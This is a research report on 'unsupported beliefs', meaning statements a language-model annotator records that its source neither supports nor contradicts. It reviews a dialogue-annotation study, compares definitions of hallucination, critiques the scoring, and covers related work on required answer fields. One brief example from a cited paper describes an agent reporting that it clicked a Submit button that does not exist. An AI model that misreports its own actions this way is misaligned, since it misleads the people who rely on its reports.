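# Unsupported Beliefs in Language-Model Annotators and Their Risk When the Model Can Act

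## Language models as annotators and what makes a belief unsupported

Annotation means attaching labels or descriptions to a source, such as a news article, an interview or a recorded conversation, so that people can count, compare or search its contents. Social scientists annotate text to measure sentiment, to detect which side of an issue a writer takes, and to study how stories frame events. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive, and two annotators often disagree. Large language models might ease these problems, because a researcher can write one instruction and apply it to thousands of passages. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes this potential but warns that even experienced researchers underestimate how much annotation error affects later analysis.

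A model annotator sometimes records a statement that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, an error that is easy to miss. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, call such an entry an unsupported belief. They think it may be harmless in an annotation file, but that if the model had agency in the task, "it would greatly impact team performance and safety". Testing that argument requires care with its terms, because researchers use "unsupported", "belief" and "agency" in several incompatible ways.

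### What a model annotator receives and returns

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used recorded conversations in which a searcher walks through a floor of rooms and boxes while a remote director guides them over an audio link. Their prompt identifies the two people, defines beliefs, goals and commitments, and includes worked examples. For each new utterance, the model also receives the recent dialogue and the prior state of the world as annotated so far.

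The model returns a structured record with nine fields. Two hold what the searcher and the director believe, and two hold second-order beliefs, which are what each person believes the other believes. The rest cover each person's commitments and goal, and what both believe in common. If an utterance changes nothing, the model should write "no change". The records for a whole conversation form a mental model trace, an utterance-by-utterance account of what each speaker believes, wants and has agreed to do.

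In one of the worked examples, the searcher asks whether they are supposed to get the green boxes, the director thinks so, and the searcher answers "Okay." The correct output fills two fields, recording that the searcher's goal is to get the green boxes and that both people share that goal. The other seven fields stay at "no change". The word "okay" states neither entry, so an annotator has to infer both from the exchange before it. A ban on inference would make the task impossible, so the annotation rule has to distinguish inferences the source supports from those it doesn't.

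### Three relations between a source and a statement

Call the source S and the recorded statement p. They can stand in one of three relations:

- S entails p: if S is true, p must be true.
- S contradicts p: if S is true, p must be false.
- S does neither: S could be true whether p is true or false.

These definitions come from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence bears on the truth of another. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives them in almost this form and uses the standard term "neutral" for the case where S does neither. An unsupported belief is a recorded statement that is neutral with respect to its source.

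Suppose a director asks, "Is the box on the table green?" and the searcher replies, "No, it's blue, and the door behind it is shut." If an annotator writes that the box is blue, that statement is supported. The statement "the box is green" is false. Recording the box but not the door is an omission if the ground truth (the reference record against which researchers score annotations) includes the door. The statement "the door is locked" is unsupported, because a shut door may be unlocked and the exchange doesn't establish whether this one is.

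People agree least on the neutral relation. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They then collected five labels for each of 56,941 sentence pairs. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. People disagree partly because it can be unclear what a sentence refers to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same boat, but is neutral if they describe different boats. The same confusion can arise many times in a long conversation about rooms, boxes and doors, so people will disagree to some extent about which beliefs to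 count as unsupported.

### Support depends on which source counts

The transcript doesn't show whether the door is locked, but a video might. If footage shows the searcher trying the handle and failing to open the door, the statement that it is locked gains support. If the door swings open, the statement is false, and if the camera never turns that way, the statement stays unsupported. In their study, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave the models only text, while the people writing the ground truth also had video from the searcher's head-mounted camera.

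Their definition also mixes two tests. It counts a belief as unsupported when the ground truth or another annotator neither supports nor contradicts it. But the ground truth contains only what human annotators chose to record. If a model inferred something that the conversation plainly entails but the annotators left out, a comparison with their record would flag a supported statement as unsupported.

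World knowledge also makes it harder to decide whether a statement is unsupported. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A model's summary said he won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the green jacket goes to the Masters winner, but the article doesn't include that fact. The paper puts such sentences in a separate category, "Out-Dependent", because the document entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. A sentence is "Fabricated" if the document does not contradict it but does not entail it even with outside knowledge.

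A reported rate of unsupported statements means little unless readers know what outside knowledge the annotator was allowed to use. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. About 74% were faithful to the document, 12% were Fabricated and 9% were Out-Dependent. So roughly two in five of the sentences that the documents neither supported nor contradicted become supported once outside knowledge counts as part of the source. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were in a "Not Sure" group, which across all models consisted almost entirely of Out-Dependent sentences.

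### Faithful is not the same as true

An unsupported statement can be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example based on a BBC article about the contest for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, as did the journalist's own summary.

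Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and 76.9% of those written by journalists contained something the article didn't support. The journalists knew things that the rest of the article left out. By contrast, more than 90% of the unsupported or distorted content from the best system in the study was wrong. That system predates today's large models, so the figure is a poor guide to current error rates. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) looked at similar summaries in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* and found that much of the content readers could not infer from the source was consistent with world knowledge.

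Researchers distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source at hand, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts this usage from Maynez and colleagues. The two can conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factual but unfaithful.

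A researcher who annotates dialogue mostly needs faithfulness, because the aim is to describe what the conversation conveys, but a person walking towards the door needs to know whether it is actually locked.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

"Hallucination" is the usual word for model output without support in the source or in fact, and unsupported beliefs are one kind. Most papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic and credit the split to Maynez and colleagues. They usually say that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be checked against it, but this wording is closer to Ji and colleagues' than to Maynez and colleagues'.

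Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source, while an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Under the later wording, the same phrase would be extrinsic. *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026) still uses the original version because it classifies how a model goes wrong, and adds a separate label for paraphrases that shift the meaning.

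Bang and colleagues moved the line again. They measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and intrinsic hallucination against the input, and their intrinsic class takes in content that the input merely fails to support. (Their definition of extrinsic keeps the old phrase about content the input can neither support nor refute, so the two classes overlap.)

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) made a more radical proposal in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. They argue that every definition of hallucination assumes three things, usually without stating them: a reference world that fixes what is true, a view that determines how much of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. Given these, each claim in an output is true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination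 if at least one claim is false, and unknown claims do not count. In one of their examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, as two million. They mark the claim as unknown because no document states its population.

Applied to the dialogue about the box, the four definitions give different verdicts on the same statements:

| Recorded statement | Relation to the dialogue | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
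|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is green | Contradicted | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | False: hallucination |
| The door is blue | Neither | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Unknown: not hallucination |
| The door is locked | Neither | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Unknown: not hallucination |

This report uses "hallucination" in its wider sense, which includes claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. An annotator who writes "the door is locked" when the source leaves this open misreports the source, even if the door turns out to be locked, because the entry presents the matter as settled. There is a fair case for the strict rule of Liu and colleagues, which excludes such claims, since nobody has shown them to be wrong and calling them errors prejudges the matter. But a count that followed this rule would miss unsupported beliefs altogether.

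The framework is still useful because it shows that whether a claim counts as "unknown" depends on whether the reference world is complete. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click "Submit" on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent reports clicking a Submit button. Because the page's code lists every button, the claim that a Submit button exists is false. A transcript, however, leaves out most facts about most doors, so a plausible invention about a door counts as unknown.

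### What "belief" and "agency" mean

In this setting, a belief is a recorded statement that a system may later rely on. The word implies nothing about the model's inner life.

A record of what someone believes can be accurate even when the belief is false. "The director believes there is a blue box in the corner" is a statement about the director. In the search task, the director's map contained deliberate mistakes, so a conversation could fully support that statement even if the corner was empty.

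People often talk harmlessly about what machines believe. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of a phone that "thinks we're in the car park", which nobody takes literally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use the word in a more demanding sense. They treat a model's belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, estimate it from the model's answers to some questions, and test whether it predicts the answers to others. They used 16 differently worded prompts for each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For highly capable models, a single number ranked the unseen answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index where 1 is perfect. They conclude that "belief" is a useful term for predicting such models, and they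 leave the philosophical question open. An annotation entry doesn't require a belief in this sense, since a model can write "The door is locked" in a file whether or not it would bet on the door being locked.

"Agency" has no settled definition either, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) understand it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and break it into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy matters most for an annotator. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes it as the ability to interact directly with an environment. Giving a model agency means letting its outputs take effect as actions, through a software tool, a robot or a person who follows its instructions.

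An annotator can gain the ability to act through a small change that leaves its annotation work the same. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that a model which tracks a team's shared understanding could also speak up when that understanding drifts. The sentence "the door is locked" has no effect in a file until a researcher reads it, but over the audio link it could send the searcher the long way round or away from an exit. The model's autonomy affects who can stop such a mistake. If a person approves every instruction before the searcher hears it, the model has some efficacy and very little autonomy, and that person can still ask how anyone knows the door is locked.

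## Unsupported beliefs measured in a two-person search task

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz counted unsupported beliefs in annotations of six recorded conversations. Every annotator, human or model, produced some, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most, at more than one per utterance. The finding that the three models in the study recorded more unsupported beliefs than people did is probably right, but the exact rates are much less reliable, mainly because each model judged its own annotations. The study dates from September 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 in the proceedings of SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research.

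### The search task and its flawed map

The conversations come from the Cooperative Remote Search Task corpus, or CReST, which Eberhard, Nicholson and colleagues (2010) introduced in *The Indiana “Cooperative Remote Search Task” (CReST) Corpus*. A searcher wearing a helmet with a phone and a small video camera walked through six connected offices and the hallway around them. A director sat in another building, looked at a map on a computer screen and talked to the searcher over a hands-free telephone line. Neither knew the place beforehand.

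The map showed a cardboard box, blue boxes with coloured blocks inside and eight empty pink boxes. The director had to guide the searcher to the cardboard box at the far end, and the searcher had to put the blocks from the blue boxes into it. The searcher also had to report eight green boxes that were missing from the map, so that the director could mark them. After five minutes, an experimenter interrupted to tell the pair that they had three minutes left and also had to put a yellow block in each pink box. Pairs averaged 13 out of a possible 24 points.

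The director's map showed three blue boxes that did not exist and left out one that did, so a director could sincerely believe in a box that wasn't there.

The talk is also messy, with false starts, "um" and many okays. Eberhard and colleagues classified 37% of the okays as only introducing the speaker's next move. Their coders relied partly on intonation, which a transcript doesn't record, to tell an "okay" that means "I agree" from one that means "go on". They started with seven pairs of people, and the corpus later grew to 23 pairs and about 40,000 words.

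### Five sets of annotations

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used all six dialogues that came with a video from the searcher's camera. The dialogues contain 1,142 utterances in total, with 147 to 241 in each. Three models annotated each dialogue: OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a Google Gemma model with 8.5 billion parameters that ran locally. For every utterance, each model filled in the nine fields or wrote "no change".

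Two people annotated the same dialogues without the video, first separately and then together until they agreed. Another pair did the same with the video, which showed the searcher's view, the director's map and a moving marker for the searcher's position. The second pair's annotations became the ground truth. Each dialogue therefore had five sets of annotations, and the researchers compared the other four with the ground truth.

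The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the models knew about the building. An appendix caption mentions labels for rooms and objects "as given to the LLM", but Kowalyshyn and Scheutz state elsewhere that the models had to infer everything about the environment from the utterances. The rest of the paper fits the second account, including the suggestion that future work should give models a map.

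### Four types of discrepancy

A language-model judge compared each set of annotations with the ground truth and listed the mismatches. The ground-truth state of person x after utterance t, `M*_t(x)`, is the set of propositions that the annotators with video attributed to that person. `M_t(x)` is the same person's state according to an annotator without video. If `M*_t(searcher)` contains `at(searcher, r3)` and `M_t(searcher)` contains `at(searcher, r2)`, the annotator without video has placed the searcher in room 2 when the ground truth is room 3.

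The revised version of the study defines four types of discrepancy:

- Omission: `M*_t(x)` contains a proposition p, and `M_t(x)` does not.
- Unsupported belief: `M_t(x)` contains p, and `M*_t(x)` neither confirms nor contradicts it.
- False belief: `M_t(x)` contains p where `M*_t(x)` contains some other proposition q, and p is wrong without being the direct negation of q. For example, the annotator writes `green_box(r3)` for the director, and the ground truth has `pink_box(r3)`.
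- Belief contradiction: `M_t(searcher)` places the green box in room 3, while `M_t(director)` places it in room 2.

The last definition is odd because it compares two people within a single set of annotations. When the map is flawed, the searcher and the director sometimes disagree about where a box is, and an annotator who records that disagreement is right.

The judge's prompt used a different definition, in which a contradiction means that one annotator records a belief and the other records its negation. This is close to the wording in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's earlier version. In the prompt's examples, one set of annotations puts the searcher at the cardboard box and the other puts them at room 1, which the prompt labels a contradiction. It labels "in room r" against "not in room r" a false belief. Under the formal definitions, those two labels should be swapped.

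This probably explains why the judges reported 2,883 contradictions and only 51 false beliefs. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz instead attribute the difference to the annotator's option of writing "no change" rather than committing to a mistake. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,601 unsupported beliefs the models added when they could have written "no change". Contradictions and false beliefs are best read together, as cases where the judge thought the annotator was wrong.

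This problem affects unsupported beliefs less, since the prompt and the paper describe them in similar terms. But under the prompt's instructions, the judge puts each mismatch under "one or more" types, so the same entry can be counted under two types.

### How the score works

For each annotator and dialogue, the score adds up the discrepancies, divides by the length of the dialogue and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

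```
r = w_b·B + w_f·F + w_u·U + w_o·O
s = r / N
S = 1 − (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)
```

B, F, U and O are the numbers of belief contradictions, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs and omissions, and each w is a weight. N is the number of utterances. The values `s_min` and `s_max` are the lowest and highest s across all annotators and dialogues. A higher S is better. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rank contradictions as the most severe type, followed by false beliefs, unsupported beliefs and omissions, but they set every weight to 1, so the ranking has no effect on their results.

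Take Claude on Dialogue 1. It had 149 contradictions, 4 false beliefs, 231 unsupported beliefs and 144 omissions, or 528 discrepancies over 173 utterances, which gives s = 3.052. The lowest s in the study is o3-mini's on Dialogue 2, where 120 discrepancies over 147 utterances give 0.816. The highest is Claude's on Dialogue 3, at 745 over 225, or 3.311. So

```
S = 1 − (3.052 − 0.816) / (3.311 − 0.816) = 0.104
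```

The score only ranks annotators against each other. On Dialogue 2, o3-mini gets a perfect 1.000 despite 120 discrepancies, 41 of them unsupported beliefs. Adding a much worse model to the study would raise almost every other annotator's score, even if their annotations stayed the same.

The score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes an annotator makes. On Dialogue 1, the scores were similar, with o3-mini at 0.917, Gemma at 0.896 and the people without video at 0.894. But o3-mini had 86 unsupported beliefs, Gemma had 62 and the people had 8. Unsupported beliefs therefore need to be counted directly rather than inferred from the score.

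### What the judges counted

These are the totals over all six dialogues:

| Annotator | Contradictions | False beliefs | Unsupported beliefs | Omissions | All | Unsupported per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 25 | 1,510 | 930 | 3,396 | 1.32 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 18 | 645 | 394 | 1,238 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 813 | 5 | 446 | 1 | 1,265 | 0.39 |
| People without video | 958 | 3 | 233 | 383 | 1,577 | 0.20 |

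(The published totals for Dialogue 1 don't all match their own rows. The paper prints 530 for Claude, 204 for o3-mini and 188 for people, where the rows add up to 528, 177 and 187. The published scores fit the row sums, and so do the figures on Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's conference poster, so the printed totals are probably slips.)

Human annotators had more discrepancies than o3-mini or Gemma, and more contradictions than any model, but they rarely added unsupported beliefs. Such beliefs made up 15% of their discrepancies, compared with 35% for Gemma, 44% for Claude and 52% for o3-mini.

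The averages hide a strange jump, which shows up in the number of unsupported beliefs per utterance in each dialogue:

| Dialogue | Utterances | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3-mini | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 225 | 1.36 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 162 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 241 | 1.26 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
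| 6 | 194 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

In the first three dialogues, the human annotators without video recorded 25 unsupported beliefs over 545 utterances. In the last three they recorded 208 over 597 utterances, more than seven times the rate. The rate for o3-mini roughly doubled, while Claude's and Gemma's hardly changed. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz don't comment on this. If the later dialogues were simply harder, Claude's and Gemma's rates should have risen too. Perhaps the human annotators relaxed their own rules over time, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

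The average human rate of 0.20 describes neither half of the data well. In Dialogue 4, people had fewer unsupported beliefs than any model, but only by one: they had 52 and Gemma had 53.

### Three examples from the first half-minute

The revised version prints three examples, all from the first 30 seconds of Dialogue 1. At 22 seconds, the director describes a cubicle on the searcher's right, saying "uh" partway through, and asks about a door straight ahead. o3-mini recorded that the director's goal was to confirm features of the environment to navigate accurately. The ground truth has no such goal, so the entry counts as unsupported, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suspect that the "uh" prompted o3-mini to add it. But a director who asks what is in front of the searcher plausibly wants to confirm it, whether or not they say "uh".

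At 27 seconds someone says "yes". Gemma recorded a second-order belief that the searcher knows where the platform and the cubicle are. This belief also counts as unsupported. Gemma may well have read too much into a short answer, but the models' instructions include a worked example in which a "yes" fills both second-order fields, so Gemma was copying that pattern.

The remaining example is a success. At three seconds a speaker says "okay so u:m", and Claude correctly recorded no change.

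On their poster, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz list as a key finding that spatial ambiguity and disfluencies "systematically trigger errors". Three examples can't establish that, and the Claude example is evidence against it, since the utterance is almost entirely disfluency and led to no error. A proper test would compare error rates in utterances with and without disfluencies. It would be fairly easy to run, because the CReST corpus already has labels for filled pauses, repetitions and repairs.

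### Each model judged itself

Each model judged its own annotations, and Claude also judged the human ones. Claude's count of 1,510 unsupported beliefs may therefore exceed Gemma's 446 because Claude invented more or because it flagged more. Gemma's single omission in 1,142 utterances looks suspicious for the same reason. People who spent hours on the same dialogues missed 383 things, so it is more likely that Gemma, a small model, seldom flags omissions than that it made only one. Having all three models judge all four sets of annotations would have separated differences in annotating from differences in judging.

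The cleanest comparison available is between Claude and the people, because Claude judged both. The gap is 1,510 for Claude to 233 for the people. If a model tends to judge its own work leniently, the true gap is larger.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges by hand on Dialogue 1, pooling all four types of discrepancy:

| Annotations by | Judge | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
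| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 88% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 | 79% |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 73% |

They conclude that the models did "a fairly good job" as judges and use them for all six dialogues. That seems generous, given that almost half the flags on the human annotations were wrong. The human annotators are narrowly behind o3-mini and Gemma on the raw numbers, but counting only the correct flags puts them ahead, with 98 discrepancies to the best model's 147.

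The check pools the types, so it doesn't give an accuracy for unsupported beliefs alone. In the worst case, every wrong flag a judge made on a model was for an unsupported belief. Claude's count on Dialogue 1 would then fall from 231 to 86, o3-mini's from 86 to 64, and Gemma's from 62 to 23. These are all still well above the 8 that Claude flagged for people, so false alarms can't explain why the models look worse on that dialogue.

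The check measured how many of the judges' flags were right, but not how many errors they missed. Missed errors could, in principle, affect the comparison between the people and Gemma. If Claude overlooked many unsupported beliefs in the human annotations, the human count of 8 is too low. There was also no check on Dialogues 4 to 6, where the people and Gemma come out almost level.

### A fair reading can count as unsupported

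The judge compared the model's annotations with the ground-truth annotations, so it could flag an inference that the conversation supports. The paper's standard example is such an inference. An annotator records that the searcher's goal is to follow the director's directions, at a point where the ground truth has no update to that goal. In an earlier version of the paper, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz concede that the entry "isn't necessarily incorrect", but call it irrelevant and not grounded in any dialogue.

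In this task, though, following the director's directions is largely the searcher's job. The ground truth probably omits this goal because the annotations record changes, and the searcher had the goal from the start. Recording it at the fortieth utterance is redundant, which is a different and much milder flaw than inventing a locked door. The published counts do not separate the two.

How much an annotator should infer depends partly on the instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, reports that several labels for the same passage could be plausible, and that guidelines must state whether to record implicit meanings, explicit ones or both. In the search task, the models' prompt asked for both. The people received instructions and examples from the experimenter and then wrote without a template, although the search-task paper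 also states that people and models used the same structure. If the annotators with video thought their job was to note what mattered, while the models noted whatever they could infer, many unsupported beliefs result only from that difference in approach.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report 100% agreement after the annotators had resolved their differences. That procedure always produces 100%, so the figure doesn't show how often two people with the same video agreed before they talked. Belief labels made separately can be fairly consistent. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labeled which statements each group member accepted, doubted or rejected, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.81. Without a similar figure for the search task, we can't tell how many of the models' extra beliefs a second pair of people would also have recorded.

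When a searcher silently picks up a block, annotators watching the video can record it, but someone reading only the transcript can't. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish such cases from bad inferences in their discussion but not in their counts. This mostly inflates the count of omissions and has less effect on the count of unsupported beliefs, which are things the model added.

### Wordy annotators have more chances to err

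Dividing by the number of utterances corrects for dialogue length but not for how much an annotator writes. Each utterance has nine fields, so an annotator can fill up to 10,278 fields across the six dialogues. If each flag concerns one field, Claude put an unsupported belief in about 15% of them, o3-mini in 6%, Gemma in 4% and people in 2%.

A researcher deciding whether to trust a given entry also needs to know the share of recorded statements that are unsupported. Calculating it requires knowing how often each annotator wrote "no change", which the paper doesn't report. If, for illustration, Claude filled four fields per utterance and people filled one field every second utterance, about 33% of Claude's entries and about 41% of the human ones would be unsupported, reversing the ranking. The real fill rates may be nothing like this, but the authors could calculate the shares from data they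 already have.

One inference can fill several related fields, which makes the problem worse. In the worked example with the "yes", the searcher confirms that there is a filing cabinet ahead, and the correct output records this as the searcher's belief, as a second-order belief in each direction and as a common belief. A model that reads too much into a "yes" could therefore be flagged four times for one mistake.

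Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that differences in wordiness remain after they divide by length. They add that a model that makes fewer updates may have fewer omissions by design. This seems backwards, because an annotator that writes less should omit more and have fewer unsupported beliefs.

### Errors do not clearly build up over a dialogue

Dialogues 3 and 5 had the most discrepancies overall, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that their length made them harder to track. But they are the two longest dialogues, so they would have high counts even if every utterance were equally difficult. The rate of unsupported beliefs per utterance did not consistently rise with length. Claude and o3-mini had their highest rates in Dialogue 4, the second shortest, and Claude's rate in Dialogue 5, the longest, was below its average.

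Errors could still accumulate within a dialogue, because each annotation builds on the prior state. The revised version includes an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The model had a very large effect (F = 99.82), but the utterance's position had no detectable effect (F = 0.593; chance alone produces values around 1).

This test seems to cover only Dialogue 1. The paper describes its 519 observations as matched across dialogues, but 519 is exactly three models times the 173 utterances of Dialogue 1. The paper also calls the analysis two-way, but the reported degrees of freedom (516 and 346) fit two separate one-way tests. A one-way test of position treats the large differences between models as noise. Combining the published figures into a two-way test raises F for position to about 0.92, which still shows no sign of an effect.

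The test could still have missed a slow drift, because it treats each of the 173 positions as a separate category, with three observations in each, and ignores their order. A regression on position, ideally across all six dialogues, is needed to check whether unsupported beliefs are more common at later utterances. So the evidence doesn't support the idea that errors build up, but it's too weak to rule it out.

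### Newer models and related tasks

o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were current in 2025, and far stronger models have replaced them since. As of December 2026 there seems to be no published replication with newer ones, so the rates above shouldn't be read as estimates for today's models. A few studies from 2026 come close enough to be informative.

In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) applied the same four types to 20 new pairs of people who searched for objects in a video game. An unnamed language model found 1,447 discrepancies, most of them omissions. Unsupported beliefs were rare, and the eight-minute levels that had any usually had no more than two. The earlier study measured an annotator's mistakes, but this one measured discrepancies between two teammates, so the low count doesn't show that models had stopped inventing beliefs. The new study's example of an unsupported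 belief is a rescuer who reports tapping sounds that nobody else can confirm. The method has no ground truth for detecting a belief that the model made up and attributed to the rescuer.

Zhu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on puzzles in which three directors, who each see one side of a target structure, guide a builder assembling it from Lego blocks. They gave the models a record of the speech, gestures and actions and asked what the group jointly believed. The models were GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 used for any answers it left out, and two small open models. The researchers scored the overlap between each model's list of beliefs and a reference list, from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). The best model averaged 0.29 per turn and reached 0.36 for whole dialogues.

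Those scores are low partly because of the reference list. It was generated by rules such as "saying is believing", and its beliefs overlapped with the structure the groups built by only 0.37. The measure also penalises invented and missed beliefs in the same way, so it doesn't give a rate of unsupported beliefs. The scores do suggest that tracking what a group believes was still difficult for a model like GPT-5.

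Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose that maps or images might reduce unsupported beliefs, and a similar task provides some evidence on this. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, used 128 dialogues in which one person guides another along a route and each has a slightly different map. If one map has two parked vans and the other has one, both people might say "the parked van" and mean different vans. The researchers marked 13,077 such expressions and asked models whether the two people understood each one in the same way.

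Li and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts images. Giving it both maps raised its overall score from 0.591 to 0.671. It recognised when the two people shared an interpretation 82% of the time, up from 59%, but noticed when they didn't only 52% of the time, down from 68%. Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect, so the images themselves did not cause the change. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people had understood each other. They saw this to varying degrees in four other small models, but it is not known whether large models do the same.

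With the director's map, a model annotating the search task might make fewer mistakes about which room a box is in. But it might also start recording, in the field for common beliefs, that both people know about boxes neither has mentioned, including the three blue ones that don't exist.

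## How the annotation task leads a model to fill gaps

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz gave all three models the same prompt. They chose the one that performed best among several they tried, including prompts that assigned the model a persona or asked it to reason in steps, but they don't report the comparison. Their study therefore can't show which parts of the task led models to record unsupported beliefs. Other researchers have varied some of those parts one at a time, and their results point mainly to the answer format and to how the instructions handle missing evidence. For second-order beliefs and hesitations, the explanation is plausible but still has little evidence to support it.

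### What the search-task prompt rewards

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz prompt the model to "logically deduce/induce/abduce" what the two people believe, want and have agreed to do. Deduction gives only what must follow from the words. Induction generalises from cases, and abduction picks the best explanation for what someone said, so both can lead from true evidence to a false conclusion. If a searcher says "I'm turning round", the model might infer by abduction that they reached a dead end, which the dialogue doesn't entail.

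The prompt also allows "no change" in every field, but in both of its worked examples a one-word reply ("Okay", "yes") produces new entries. Neither example shows an utterance that changes nothing, so a model that learns from them has only seen short replies treated as expressing beliefs.

"No change" also has to cover both cases where the belief stayed the same and cases where the evidence is insufficient to tell. Suppose the director says there should be a door and the searcher answers "mm". The annotator can record that the searcher believes there is a door, or that nothing changed, but not that the evidence is insufficient. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a similar problem in text classification, where coding all unclear cases the same way may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

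One rule in the prompt conflicts with the worked example about the filing cabinet. According to the rule, asking about something suggests that the speaker did not already believe it. But directors in this task often ask about things they can see on the map, to check where the searcher is. In the example, the correct output leaves the director's belief at "no change" after the searcher's "yes", which makes sense only if the director already believed the cabinet was there.

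### Missing perception and required fields

Like the models, the people who annotated the search task without video couldn't see the rooms, yet they recorded far fewer unsupported beliefs than the models did overall. Not seeing the rooms leaves gaps in what an annotator knows, but something else makes the annotator fill them.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) kept the missing information the same and changed only the answer format. One set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, plus a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The model had to report the customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quote. It answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form that required every field and accepted neither.

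GPT-5.5 invented nothing in the first two formats. With the required fields, it invented something in all 20 trials, typically inferring from the priority and earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". It never made up a quote, because it could write in that field that none was available, whereas the mood field accepted only fixed values. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

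Usman also used 40 social media posts that showed how many likes and replies they had, but not the replies themselves. These are the percentages of answers that nevertheless described what people were saying or feeling:

| Model | Prose | Form with an exit | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
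| Nine small open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

(Haiku and Opus did well in the last column mostly by refusing to fill in the form.)

Usman's conclusion that the form itself causes hallucination is clearly right for GPT-5.5, but the form explains little for Sonnet and most of the open-weight models, which invented reactions nearly as often in prose. The last column also overstates the problem for a task like the dialogue search, because a model in that condition could be honest only by breaking the format. The middle column is the closer comparison, since the search-task annotators could always answer "no change", and its results depend almost entirely on the model.

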